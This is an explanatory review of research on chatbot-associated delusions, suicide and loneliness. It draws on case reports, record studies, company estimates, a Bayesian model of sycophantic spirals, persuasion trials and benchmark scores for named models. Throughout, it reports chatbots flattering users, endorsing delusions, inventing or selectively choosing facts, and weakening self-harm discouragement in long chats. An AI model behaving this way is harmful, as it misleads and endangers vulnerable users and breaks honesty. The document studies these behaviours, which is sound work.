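A larger collection lacks transcripts but includes information about people's lives. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports that people submitted through the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. The researchers, most of them at King's College London, removed duplicates and responses with too little detail, which left 185 of the original 237. Users wrote 95 of these accounts (51%) about their own experiences, and other people, mostly close relatives and partners, wrote the remaining 90 (49%). A pair of clinicians read each account and recorded what it described.

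The same support group supplied participants to Moore and colleagues, so some people may appear in both studies, which makes agreement between the two weaker confirmation than it looks. Etienne Brisson, who runs the group, also co-wrote the King's College paper, but only the King's College researchers coded and analysed the data.

The clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts (55.1%). Of those 102, 57% involved grandiose beliefs, such as having a special identity or mission, 46% included a belief that the AI was conscious, and 34% involved persecution. Religious beliefs appeared in 18%, mystical ideas about technology in 17%, and supposed scientific discoveries in 16%. The chatbot reportedly validated the belief in 49% of the 102 cases. The lack of such a report in the other cases doesn't mean the chatbot disagreed, since many accounts were short and only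 three of the 185 clearly described a chatbot challenging the user's beliefs.

Users and relatives described rather different problems:

| What the account reported | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | Form did not ask |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Suspected new mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
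| Job loss | 13.7% | 20.0% |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% |

Morrin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the differences. People in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it, and relatives may write in only about the most severe cases. If relatives were describing much sicker people, more of those people would probably have been admitted to hospital, so the admission figures count somewhat against the second explanation. The gap is widest for isolation, which is a matter of judgement, and the relatives' form asked about it directly. The form also asked whether the person thought the AI was conscious, which may have helped make this belief the most common theme.

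The paper's overall figure for earlier mental illness, 32.4%, is too low because it combines users with relatives, who were not asked about diagnoses. Among users alone, 54.7% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, which is the better estimate, though only 8.4% mentioned a psychotic disorder. Many people who believe a chatbot harmed them therefore had a psychiatric history, but usually not of the psychotic illness that the term "AI psychosis" suggests.

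Relatives reported four deaths by suicide. Eleven of the 185 accounts mentioned suicidal thoughts, and five described harm to other people. The median age was 35, and only 13 accounts concerned someone under 18, so the problem as this group sees it mainly affects adults. Only eight people reported recovering, but some of the others may have recovered after the accounts were collected.

Eighty-six accounts gave a date for the start of the harm, and most of these dates fell between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to remember details across conversations. Morrin and colleagues mention both events but accept that growing use could explain the cluster. The faulty update lasted only days, so it cannot account for six months of cases by itself. The website form also opened in August 2025, and people are more likely to report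 recent experiences.

### What doctors have recorded

People can misdescribe their own illnesses, so psychiatrists' records are a useful check on self-reports. The most detailed records are case reports, in which clinicians describe a single patient's history, symptoms and treatment. Doctors tend to publish striking cases, so these reports don't show how common a problem is. They are valuable because they record the order of events and the clinicians' search for other causes.

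*You're Not Crazy* describes one of the strongest published cases of psychosis beginning with chatbot use. The patient, Ms. A, was a medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania and a good understanding of how language models work. She began using GPT-4o after going without sleep for 36 hours on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she asked the chatbot whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night pressing it to "unlock" information about him. Severe sleep loss can bring on psychotic symptoms on its own, so her doctors could not clearly separate its effects from those of the chatbot.

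Other cases present the same difficulty. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers, and she arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur, hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. She had also had a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia and intermittent confusion, and she had a mild fever and a fast heartbeat. These can be signs of a physical illness affecting the brain, and her doctors investigated extensively. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes another case, in which the clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

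Sometimes the illness clearly came before heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic drug. After six weeks he had improved only a little, and he had begun spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. If his heavy use began only after the diagnosis, the chatbot cannot have started his psychosis. It could still have made him harder to treat, but that is a separate injury and would need its own evidence.

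Clinicians have told journalists about many more patients. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises a New York Times inquiry among more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, who described overwhelmingly negative experiences. One forensic psychiatrist in California had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in a year and thought chatbots had intensified delusions in two of them before the crimes. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. These are informed opinions, but therapists who have seen troubling cases have more reason to answer a reporter than those who haven't.

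Health-record studies reduce this problem because they start from everyone a service treated. A Danish team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched more than ten million clinical notes from September 2022 to June 2025, covering nearly 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region (Petrova, *AI and mental health*, 2026). The team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings generated by ChatGPT, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes independently, settled their disagreements by discussion, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients.

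Delusions had apparently worsened in 11 of the 38 patients. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or questions about self-injury, and in five the patient had used a chatbot to count calories obsessively, worsening an eating disorder. Some of these patients went to the chatbot because they were already in trouble, and a note that a suicidal patient asked about self-injury does not show that the answer made anything worse. The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Comparing the two counts does not show whether benefit outweighs harm, because doctors have more reason to record a problem than a pleasant conversation.

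The 38 patients are about one in 1,400 of those whose records the team searched. The true number is probably higher, since staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search terms would miss most other brands. Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Østergaard as saying the study shows only "the tip of the iceberg", but also stresses that the study does not document a direct causal link. Østergaard proposed in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions, so his team may have read ambiguous notes as support for his hypothesis. He now thinks there is enough evidence to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is reasonable as medical advice, because a doctor can recommend caution on much weaker evidence than a court needs to award damages.

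An American record study points towards a different group of patients. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reviewed records at Vanderbilt, where the psychologist with seven such patients also works, so the two counts may overlap. The study linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients, and 61% of the cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis, according to *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026).

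The 61% could mean that chatbots are especially dangerous to people who are just becoming ill, who don't have a diagnosis to alert them to the risk and have no experience of doubting their own beliefs. It could also reflect age. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* gives 18 to 21 as the peak years for psychosis to begin, and cites figures from the research organisation RAND showing that 22% of Americans that age use generative AI for mental health advice. Many first episodes will therefore occur in people who confide in chatbots, whether or not the chatbots contribute. Doctors also take a fuller history from a new patient than from one they have known for years, so they may be more likely to learn that a new patient used a chatbot.

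Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The comparison could establish whether symptoms or heavy chatbot use came first, which neither logs nor clinical notes can reliably do alone.

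### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

The order of events matters because people use the label "AI psychosis" for three different situations. Someone who has never been psychotic may become so during heavy chatbot use. Someone with an existing illness may get worse. Or someone whose psychosis would have developed anyway may have delusions about AI. In the third situation, the chatbot is only the theme of the delusion, and its maker has not harmed the patient.

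Delusions have long drawn on the technology of their time. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 work on patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* compares delusions about chatbots to earlier ones about secret messages from radio, television and websites. By this argument, a patient's belief that ChatGPT is conscious or is sending signals reveals no more about the cause of the illness than a belief about the radio once did. But the commentary also acknowledges that chatbots differ from older media because they answer fluently and can seem to address the user personally. Unlike a television, a chatbot can also tell a user that his delusion is true. The comparison therefore weakens arguments based on a delusion's content but leaves open the argument that chatbots reinforce delusions by agreeing with them.

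Researchers who use the label disagree about whether it implies causation. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, uses "AI-associated psychosis" to mean only that symptoms begin or worsen while someone is using a chatbot. It says the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause or exacerbate psychosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, apply the label both to psychosis "induced" by AI and to psychosis merely associated with it, so one term covers both causation and coincidence. They propose that users' existing vulnerabilities interact with chatbots' sycophancy and tendency to state falsehoods.

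Moore and colleagues write of "AI delusions" rather than "AI psychosis" because psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking. The 185 accounts support that choice, since delusions appeared in 102 of them and hallucinations in only six. "AI-associated delusions" would be a more accurate name for most of what people have reported, though it is unlikely to replace "AI psychosis", which is catchier.

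New illness is also harder to distinguish from existing illness than the dispute suggests. The head of psychiatry at Michigan Medicine notes that psychosis often starts when someone with an underlying vulnerability experiences a trigger, such as a bereavement or a first use of a strong drug. If a chatbot can be a trigger, a person with no psychiatric record may still have been vulnerable, and the illness may have required both the vulnerability and the chatbot.

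Nobody yet knows what share of cases are new illnesses and what share are existing ones made worse. Morrin and colleagues recorded a suspected new illness in 44.9% of accounts and a worsening of an old one in 11.4%. But their raters agreed poorly on which illnesses were new, with a kappa of 0.35, and a user's family may not have known about earlier symptoms. The results so far also depend heavily on where researchers look. The Danish study searched the records of people already in psychiatric care, so it was bound to find mostly existing illness. The Vanderbilt figure of 61% comes from a hospital that sees many people at the start of an illness.

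### How many users show signs of distress

Only the chatbot companies can search enough conversations to estimate how common these problems are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a chatbot leads people towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not their own, or actions that conflict with their values. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations. A small model discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

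The larger model found severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This rating meant that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. In some conversations, Claude treated everyday coincidences as proof that people were persecuting the user, and continued for dozens of exchanges. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. If a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality.

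The ratings describe only the potential for distortion, because a transcript seldom shows whether the user believed what the chatbot wrote. The researchers therefore separately counted conversations with signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100. They think the real rate is probably higher, since a user who is harmed may never return to mention it. This count also included conversations with only moderate potential, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not give the share of severe cases that led to harm.

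Errors by the rating model could make the figures too high or too low. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step. That is a loose standard for a figure that depends on the line between "moderate" and "severe", because the model could put every borderline case on the wrong side of that line and still be within one step.

Claude distorted reality more by endorsing what users already believed than by inventing things, and users typically sought these endorsements and built on them. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average, which fits OpenAI's experience with the GPT-4o update. The potential for disempowerment in the rated conversations also seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

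OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the technology newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.07% came to 560,000 people. Each 0.15% group would be about 1.2 million people. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports better results on difficult test conversations but gives no new estimates of how many users are in distress.

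Small detection errors can badly distort these percentages because the conditions are so rare. Suppose that 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so its total would be more than twice the true number. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. The estimates could also be too low, since many people in crisis never mention it to a chatbot.

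Even a perfect count would describe the state of ChatGPT's users, not ChatGPT's effect on them. A suicide hotline would find a far higher share of suicidal callers, but that wouldn't mean the hotline had made them suicidal. The estimates do show that the chatbot's replies matter a great deal, because if more than a million people a week raise suicide with it, even a small rate of bad answers will reach many of them.

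Several of the published figures happen to be close to 0.07%, which makes them easy to confuse:

| Source | Figure | Share of what | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.07% | Users in a week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| OpenAI | 0.15% | Users in a week | Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent |
| OpenAI | 0.15% | Users in a week | Signs of heightened emotional attachment |
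| Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% | Conversations | Chatbot confirms a delusion or fabricates information |
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.048% | Conversations | Signs that the user's view of reality became distorted |
| Aarhus University | 0.07% | Psychiatric patients over nearly three years | Notes suggesting that chatbot use did harm |

### Why a list of deaths cannot show an increase

When so many people use a product, some of them will die by suicide whatever the product does. The world's suicide rate is roughly 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, if a billion people used chatbots, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or more than 1,700 a week. Many would have used a chatbot in their last days simply because they used one regularly, and some would have talked to it about dying.

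A reporter or a law firm could therefore collect hundreds of true and distressing cases without showing that chatbots had raised the number of suicides. The list would look much the same whether chatbots had caused some of the deaths or none of them. It would also omit people whom a chatbot had talked out of suicide, because their families would have no death to sue over. Chatbots could in principle cause several hundred deaths a year and prevent a larger number, and the public would hear mainly about the deaths they caused.

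A steady suicide rate does not prove that chatbots are safe. If they raised the risk among their users by 1%, suicides among users would rise from 90,000 to 90,900 a year. Those 900 additional deaths would be a terrible toll for a consumer product, but chance alone would typically shift a total of that size by about 300, so a perfect count might only just reveal the increase. No such count exists, because death records do not normally include whether the person used a chatbot. National suicide rates also often move by more than 1% in a year for other reasons.

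The real baseline would differ from 90,000 because chatbot users are not representative of the world's population. Suicide rates vary greatly with age, sex and country, and are much lower among children than adults. A different baseline would change the numbers but not remove the problem. The arithmetic is also not evidence against any particular family's claim, since a chatbot may have contributed to one death even if the total never visibly rises. To find out whether chatbots increase the risk in general, researchers have to compare users with similar non-users, or randomly assign people to different chatbots and measure what happens.

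## Testing whether chatbots cause psychological harm in general

General causation, the question of whether chatbots can cause harm at all, may have a different answer for each kind of harm. Proof that chatbots make people slightly lonelier would help a plaintiff who alleges isolation, but not one who alleges psychosis. The answer may also differ between products, since chatbots range from flattering companions to plain homework helpers.

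The most direct way to test whether chatbots cause psychological harm is to randomly assign people to use one or not. The two groups should then be alike in every other way, including how lonely or ill they were beforehand, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot. When researchers cannot assign people at random, they look for weaker signs, such as whether the harm begins after the chatbot use, whether heavier use usually brings more harm, whether there is a plausible mechanism, and whether the obvious rival explanations fail. Any of these signs can mislead on its own. For example, heavier users may be worse off because people who are already distressed use chatbots more.

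The main rival explanation is that lonely or ill people use chatbots more. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found that heavier users had smaller social networks, and noted that these users might be withdrawing from people or using chatbots to fill an existing gap. Following people over time helps only a little to separate these explanations. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. At follow-up, those using chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people and had lower wellbeing. But the follow-up survey measured all three at the same time, so some users may have lost friends during the year and then turned to the chatbot. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had also dropped out.

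### A model of how a delusional spiral develops

Sycophancy is the mechanism that researchers discuss most. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could produce a delusional spiral in someone who reasons well. The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian, who gives a claim a probability and revises it after each new piece of evidence by exactly the amount she thinks the evidence warrants.

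In the paper's example, the user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. They are in fact safe, but she starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The bot draws two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of pointing to danger.
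3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial reply gives one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever most supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if the bot has to invent it.
4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

A single number, π, sets how often the bot is sycophantic, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

A report of danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous (60%) as if they are safe (40%), so each one multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. One such report raises her belief in danger from 50% to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. A report of safety cancels one report of danger. Once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety, she is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which is the paper's threshold for a "catastrophic" spiral.

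With an impartial bot, the user almost always ends up believing the truth, because most headlines suggest that vaccines are safe. A sycophantic bot creates a feedback loop. A user who happens to hear two alarming reports voices her fear more often, the bot confirms it more often, and she becomes more afraid. The bot has no goal of convincing her that vaccines are dangerous. If she had begun by saying they were safe, it would have made her overconfident of that instead.

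The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. False certainty was very rare with an impartial bot and significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became falsely certain. They cite an estimate that leading chatbots are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.

Forbidding the bot to invent facts made spirals less common but did not end them, because the bot could still choose which true facts to mention. When the user voices her fear, a bot that always picks a fact that agrees with her can confirm a false fear 64% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the two facts points to danger. The chance for a fact picked at random is 40%. Under these rules, once the user is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, the average reply pushes her further from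 the truth. Three alarming reports in a row at the start would take her past 71%.

The researchers also modelled a user who knows that the bot may be sycophantic and tries to infer how much. She fares far better, since she notices when the bot flatters her most of the time and discounts what it tells her. A moderately sycophantic bot still misleads her more often than an impartial one, and true but selectively presented facts mislead her more than invented claims because they are harder to detect.

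The remaining risk is small, however, because a reasoner who understands exactly how the bot works is well calibrated. Averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time. The claim in the paper's title therefore depends mostly on a user who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes the bot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues would fairly answer that even a tiny increase matters with a billion users.

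The model also assumes that the user hears nothing from friends, doctors or search engines, and that she starts out undecided. Few people are undecided about whether they live in a simulation. Someone who gave that idea a 1% chance would need 23 net confirmations instead of 12, though real conversations can run to thousands of messages. The model also leaves out sleep loss, illness and affection for the chatbot. It therefore shows that sycophancy could be enough to cause a spiral, but not that it has caused any particular one.

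There is some evidence that real people and chatbots behave similarly. In an experiment reported in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) applied a statistical model to logs of real delusional chats. The model fitted much better when it allowed the chatbot's messages to influence the user's than when influence ran only from user to chatbot. That counts against the idea that the chatbot merely echoes a delusion, but the study did not assign users at random, so something outside the chat could have influenced both sides.

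### Experiments on flattery and persuasion

Flattery from a chatbot can change how people judge their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight rounds of chat, those with the sycophantic one rated themselves about a point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in a second experiment, in which 804 people read about invented conflicts. In both experiments, people trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

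These experiments measured what people intended to do right after one conversation, not what they did. In the experiment with invented conflicts, the non-sycophantic reply sided with the people who thought the user was wrong, so some of the difference may come from that reply's criticism rather than the other reply's flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead used a comparison chatbot that neither agreed nor disagreed. In its test with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make users blame the other person more.

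Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial, in which 1,364 American adults either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot 12 times over three weeks, or used no chatbot. At the end, the sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale) and almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. They spent as much time with other people, and their mood was no worse. The main effects were no stronger in people with few social ties, which suggests that mild effects are not limited to isolated users. But the chatbots kept no memory between sessions, so the trial did not test one of the features that plaintiffs blame.

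Chatbots can also change people's political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to be persuasive. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the most persuasive model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up with an earlier version of GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained after a month. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that such conversations also change behaviour, such as whether people sign a petition.

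The models were most persuasive when they presented many facts and pieces of evidence, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Giving a model personal information about the user added less than half a point to its persuasive effect. That is some evidence against the theory that chatbots are persuasive mainly because they know their users intimately, although a short questionnaire reveals much less about a user than months of confiding in a chatbot.

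*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling users a chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its influence on all 60 British policy issues tested. Sycophancy would be harder to disclose this way, because a sycophantic chatbot has no fixed position to warn users about.

These trials are strong evidence that brief conversations can change ordinary beliefs, but weak evidence about delusions. A 12-point shift in someone's opinion on housing policy is not a symptom of mental illness. The experimenters also chose the position the chatbot argued for, whereas in a delusional spiral the belief usually comes from the user.

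### Trials of loneliness and dependence

The best-known trial of chatbots' emotional effects is by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Each participant received $100, according to OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), so some may have chatted more than they otherwise would have.

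All participants used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the season or the holidays could explain both. For a given amount of use, people in the voice groups ended up a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who typed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent. The differences were tiny, with estimated effects on loneliness of 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

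The trial's most alarming result is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. This is only a correlation, though it resembles a dose-response relationship, because participants chose how long to chat. Lonely people may have chatted longer. The trial also didn't include very heavy use. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28.

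Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal workings to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with one of the versions every weekday for four weeks.

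On a 100-point scale, people with the warmer versions were about six points sadder when conversations ended and about six points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Users were most attached to a moderately warm version and seemed to find the warmest one excessive. A company could cite this as evidence that more warmth does not always mean more attachment. Plaintiffs could answer that typical models released in 2025 were closer to the moderately warm version than to either extreme. Letting the model remember earlier conversations made little difference, which weakens the claim that memory by itself fosters attachment.

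Over the month, users found the warm versions less engaging but became sadder at parting from them. The researchers looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a statistical pattern associated with addiction but not a diagnosis of it. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, although people assigned to emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics.

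The goodbye tactics described in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* prolong conversations, but Kirk and colleagues found that many users are drawn to stay even without them. At the end of the month, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, about twice the odds among people who had talked to it only once.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, and the difference was still present two weeks after the ban ended. This group also saw others in person more often. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had started asking friends and colleagues for help instead. Their emotional state and general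 wellbeing did not detectably change.

This is better evidence about established users than a trial that introduces people to a chatbot, but it has weaknesses. About 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey. Participants knew whether they had given up AI and may have expected to feel better if they had. Everyone had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. Evidence that the effect depends on the amount of use was mixed. The benefit was larger for people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but not for those who used it more each day.

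In other experiments, chatbots helped people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes research in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, texting a randomly assigned person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. These results are compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding, because a conversation with a chatbot can make someone feel less lonely that evening and still reduce the number of people they see that month.

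Chatbots designed to improve mental health have produced longer-lasting benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which loneliness fell faster over a semester among students with access to one than among those without. Students with access also felt a stronger sense of belonging at their university and became calmer, though only by 0.04 standard deviations. The review describes a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness companion had better wellbeing than those without one. Neither result is much evidence about general assistants, and Kirk and colleagues' finding of no benefit does not apply to chatbots trained to provide therapy.

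Evidence that chatbots help users on average also does not disprove general causation. A court would find that a drug can cause death even if it helps most patients and kills only a few.

### Testing new models on old conversations

Trials are slow, and companies often replace a model before researchers publish their results. The MIT trial and Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments both used GPT-4o. Researchers can test new models faster by giving them old conversations and scoring their replies. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who reported psychological harm. The excerpts came from the same collection of chat logs as the earlier study of 19 users.

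Each excerpt contains up to 20 messages. At each of the user's messages, the tested model sees the real conversation up to that point and writes its own reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, then scores the reply for behaviours linked to delusional spirals. There are 16 behaviours in all, covering sycophancy, delusional claims, claims of friendship or romance, and the encouragement or discouragement of harm. The researchers tested 16 models, the newest from spring 2026. Some of the results were:

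| Model | Endorsed a delusion (% of replies) | Discouraged self-harm (% of replies) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 37.4 |

GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o, but newer models were not always better. GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Grok 4.20, one of the newer models, had the highest rate. Larger models were not reliably safer than smaller ones.

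When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to a conversation with GPT-5.4, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This supports the allegation that safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer. It is a kind of dose-response relationship between conversation length and the chatbot's behaviour, but the test did not measure effects on users' health.

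Because the researchers picked excerpts that showed the worst behaviour, in which the original chatbots endorsed delusions in 85.4% of replies, every tested model looks like an improvement. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, scored far lower on a second attempt. Comparing the tested models with one another is fairer. The excerpts also contain the original chatbot's delusional replies, which a new model might never have written, and the user cannot respond to a better answer. Earlier tests, such as the developer Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, let models hold whole conversations, but with simulated users, and neither kind of test measures harm to a person.

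### Why trials cannot settle the question of rare, severe harm

The trials of wellbeing were far too small to detect a rare, severe harm. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would develop a serious delusion in a given month without using a chatbot, and that using one doubled the risk. In a one-month trial with 1,000 chatbot users and 1,000 non-users, researchers would expect 0.2 cases among the users and 0.1 among the non-users. They would need about 470,000 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

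An unchanged average does not rule out serious harm to a small share of users. If a chatbot made one user in 1,000 gravely ill, lowering that person's emotional health by three standard deviations, the group's average would fall by only 0.003 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues could not have distinguished that from zero, because their estimate had a margin of error of about 0.05.

The people most at risk are the hardest to study. Cheng and colleagues chose low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing participants. An ethics board probably wouldn't let researchers assign people with bipolar disorder to a flattering chatbot to see whether they became manic. Most of the trials also lasted a month or less, while some plaintiffs describe many months of use.

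For psychosis and suicide, the case for general causation therefore depends on the proposed mechanism, chat logs and case reports. Scientists concluded that smoking causes lung cancer without trials that assigned people to smoke, but they had followed large numbers of smokers and non-smokers for years and found enormous differences in risk. Nobody has comparable data on chatbots. On current evidence, it is well established that chatbots can distort people's judgement and plausible that they can worsen delusions, but much less certain that they can cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

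AI companies could run a large enough experiment. During its usual testing before a release, OpenAI could randomly give some users a less sycophantic model and compare how often each group showed signs of psychosis or mania. If the normal rate is 0.07% a week, as the company estimates, about 2.4 million users in each group would be enough to detect a 10% difference, which is less than 1% of ChatGPT's users. Signs in a conversation are not a diagnosis, and a different model might change what users reveal as well as how they feel. Even so, the results would be better evidence of whether sycophancy makes people ill than any published trial. If a company has already made such a comparison, plaintiffs' lawyers should ask for it in discovery.

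## Proving that a chatbot caused one person's injury

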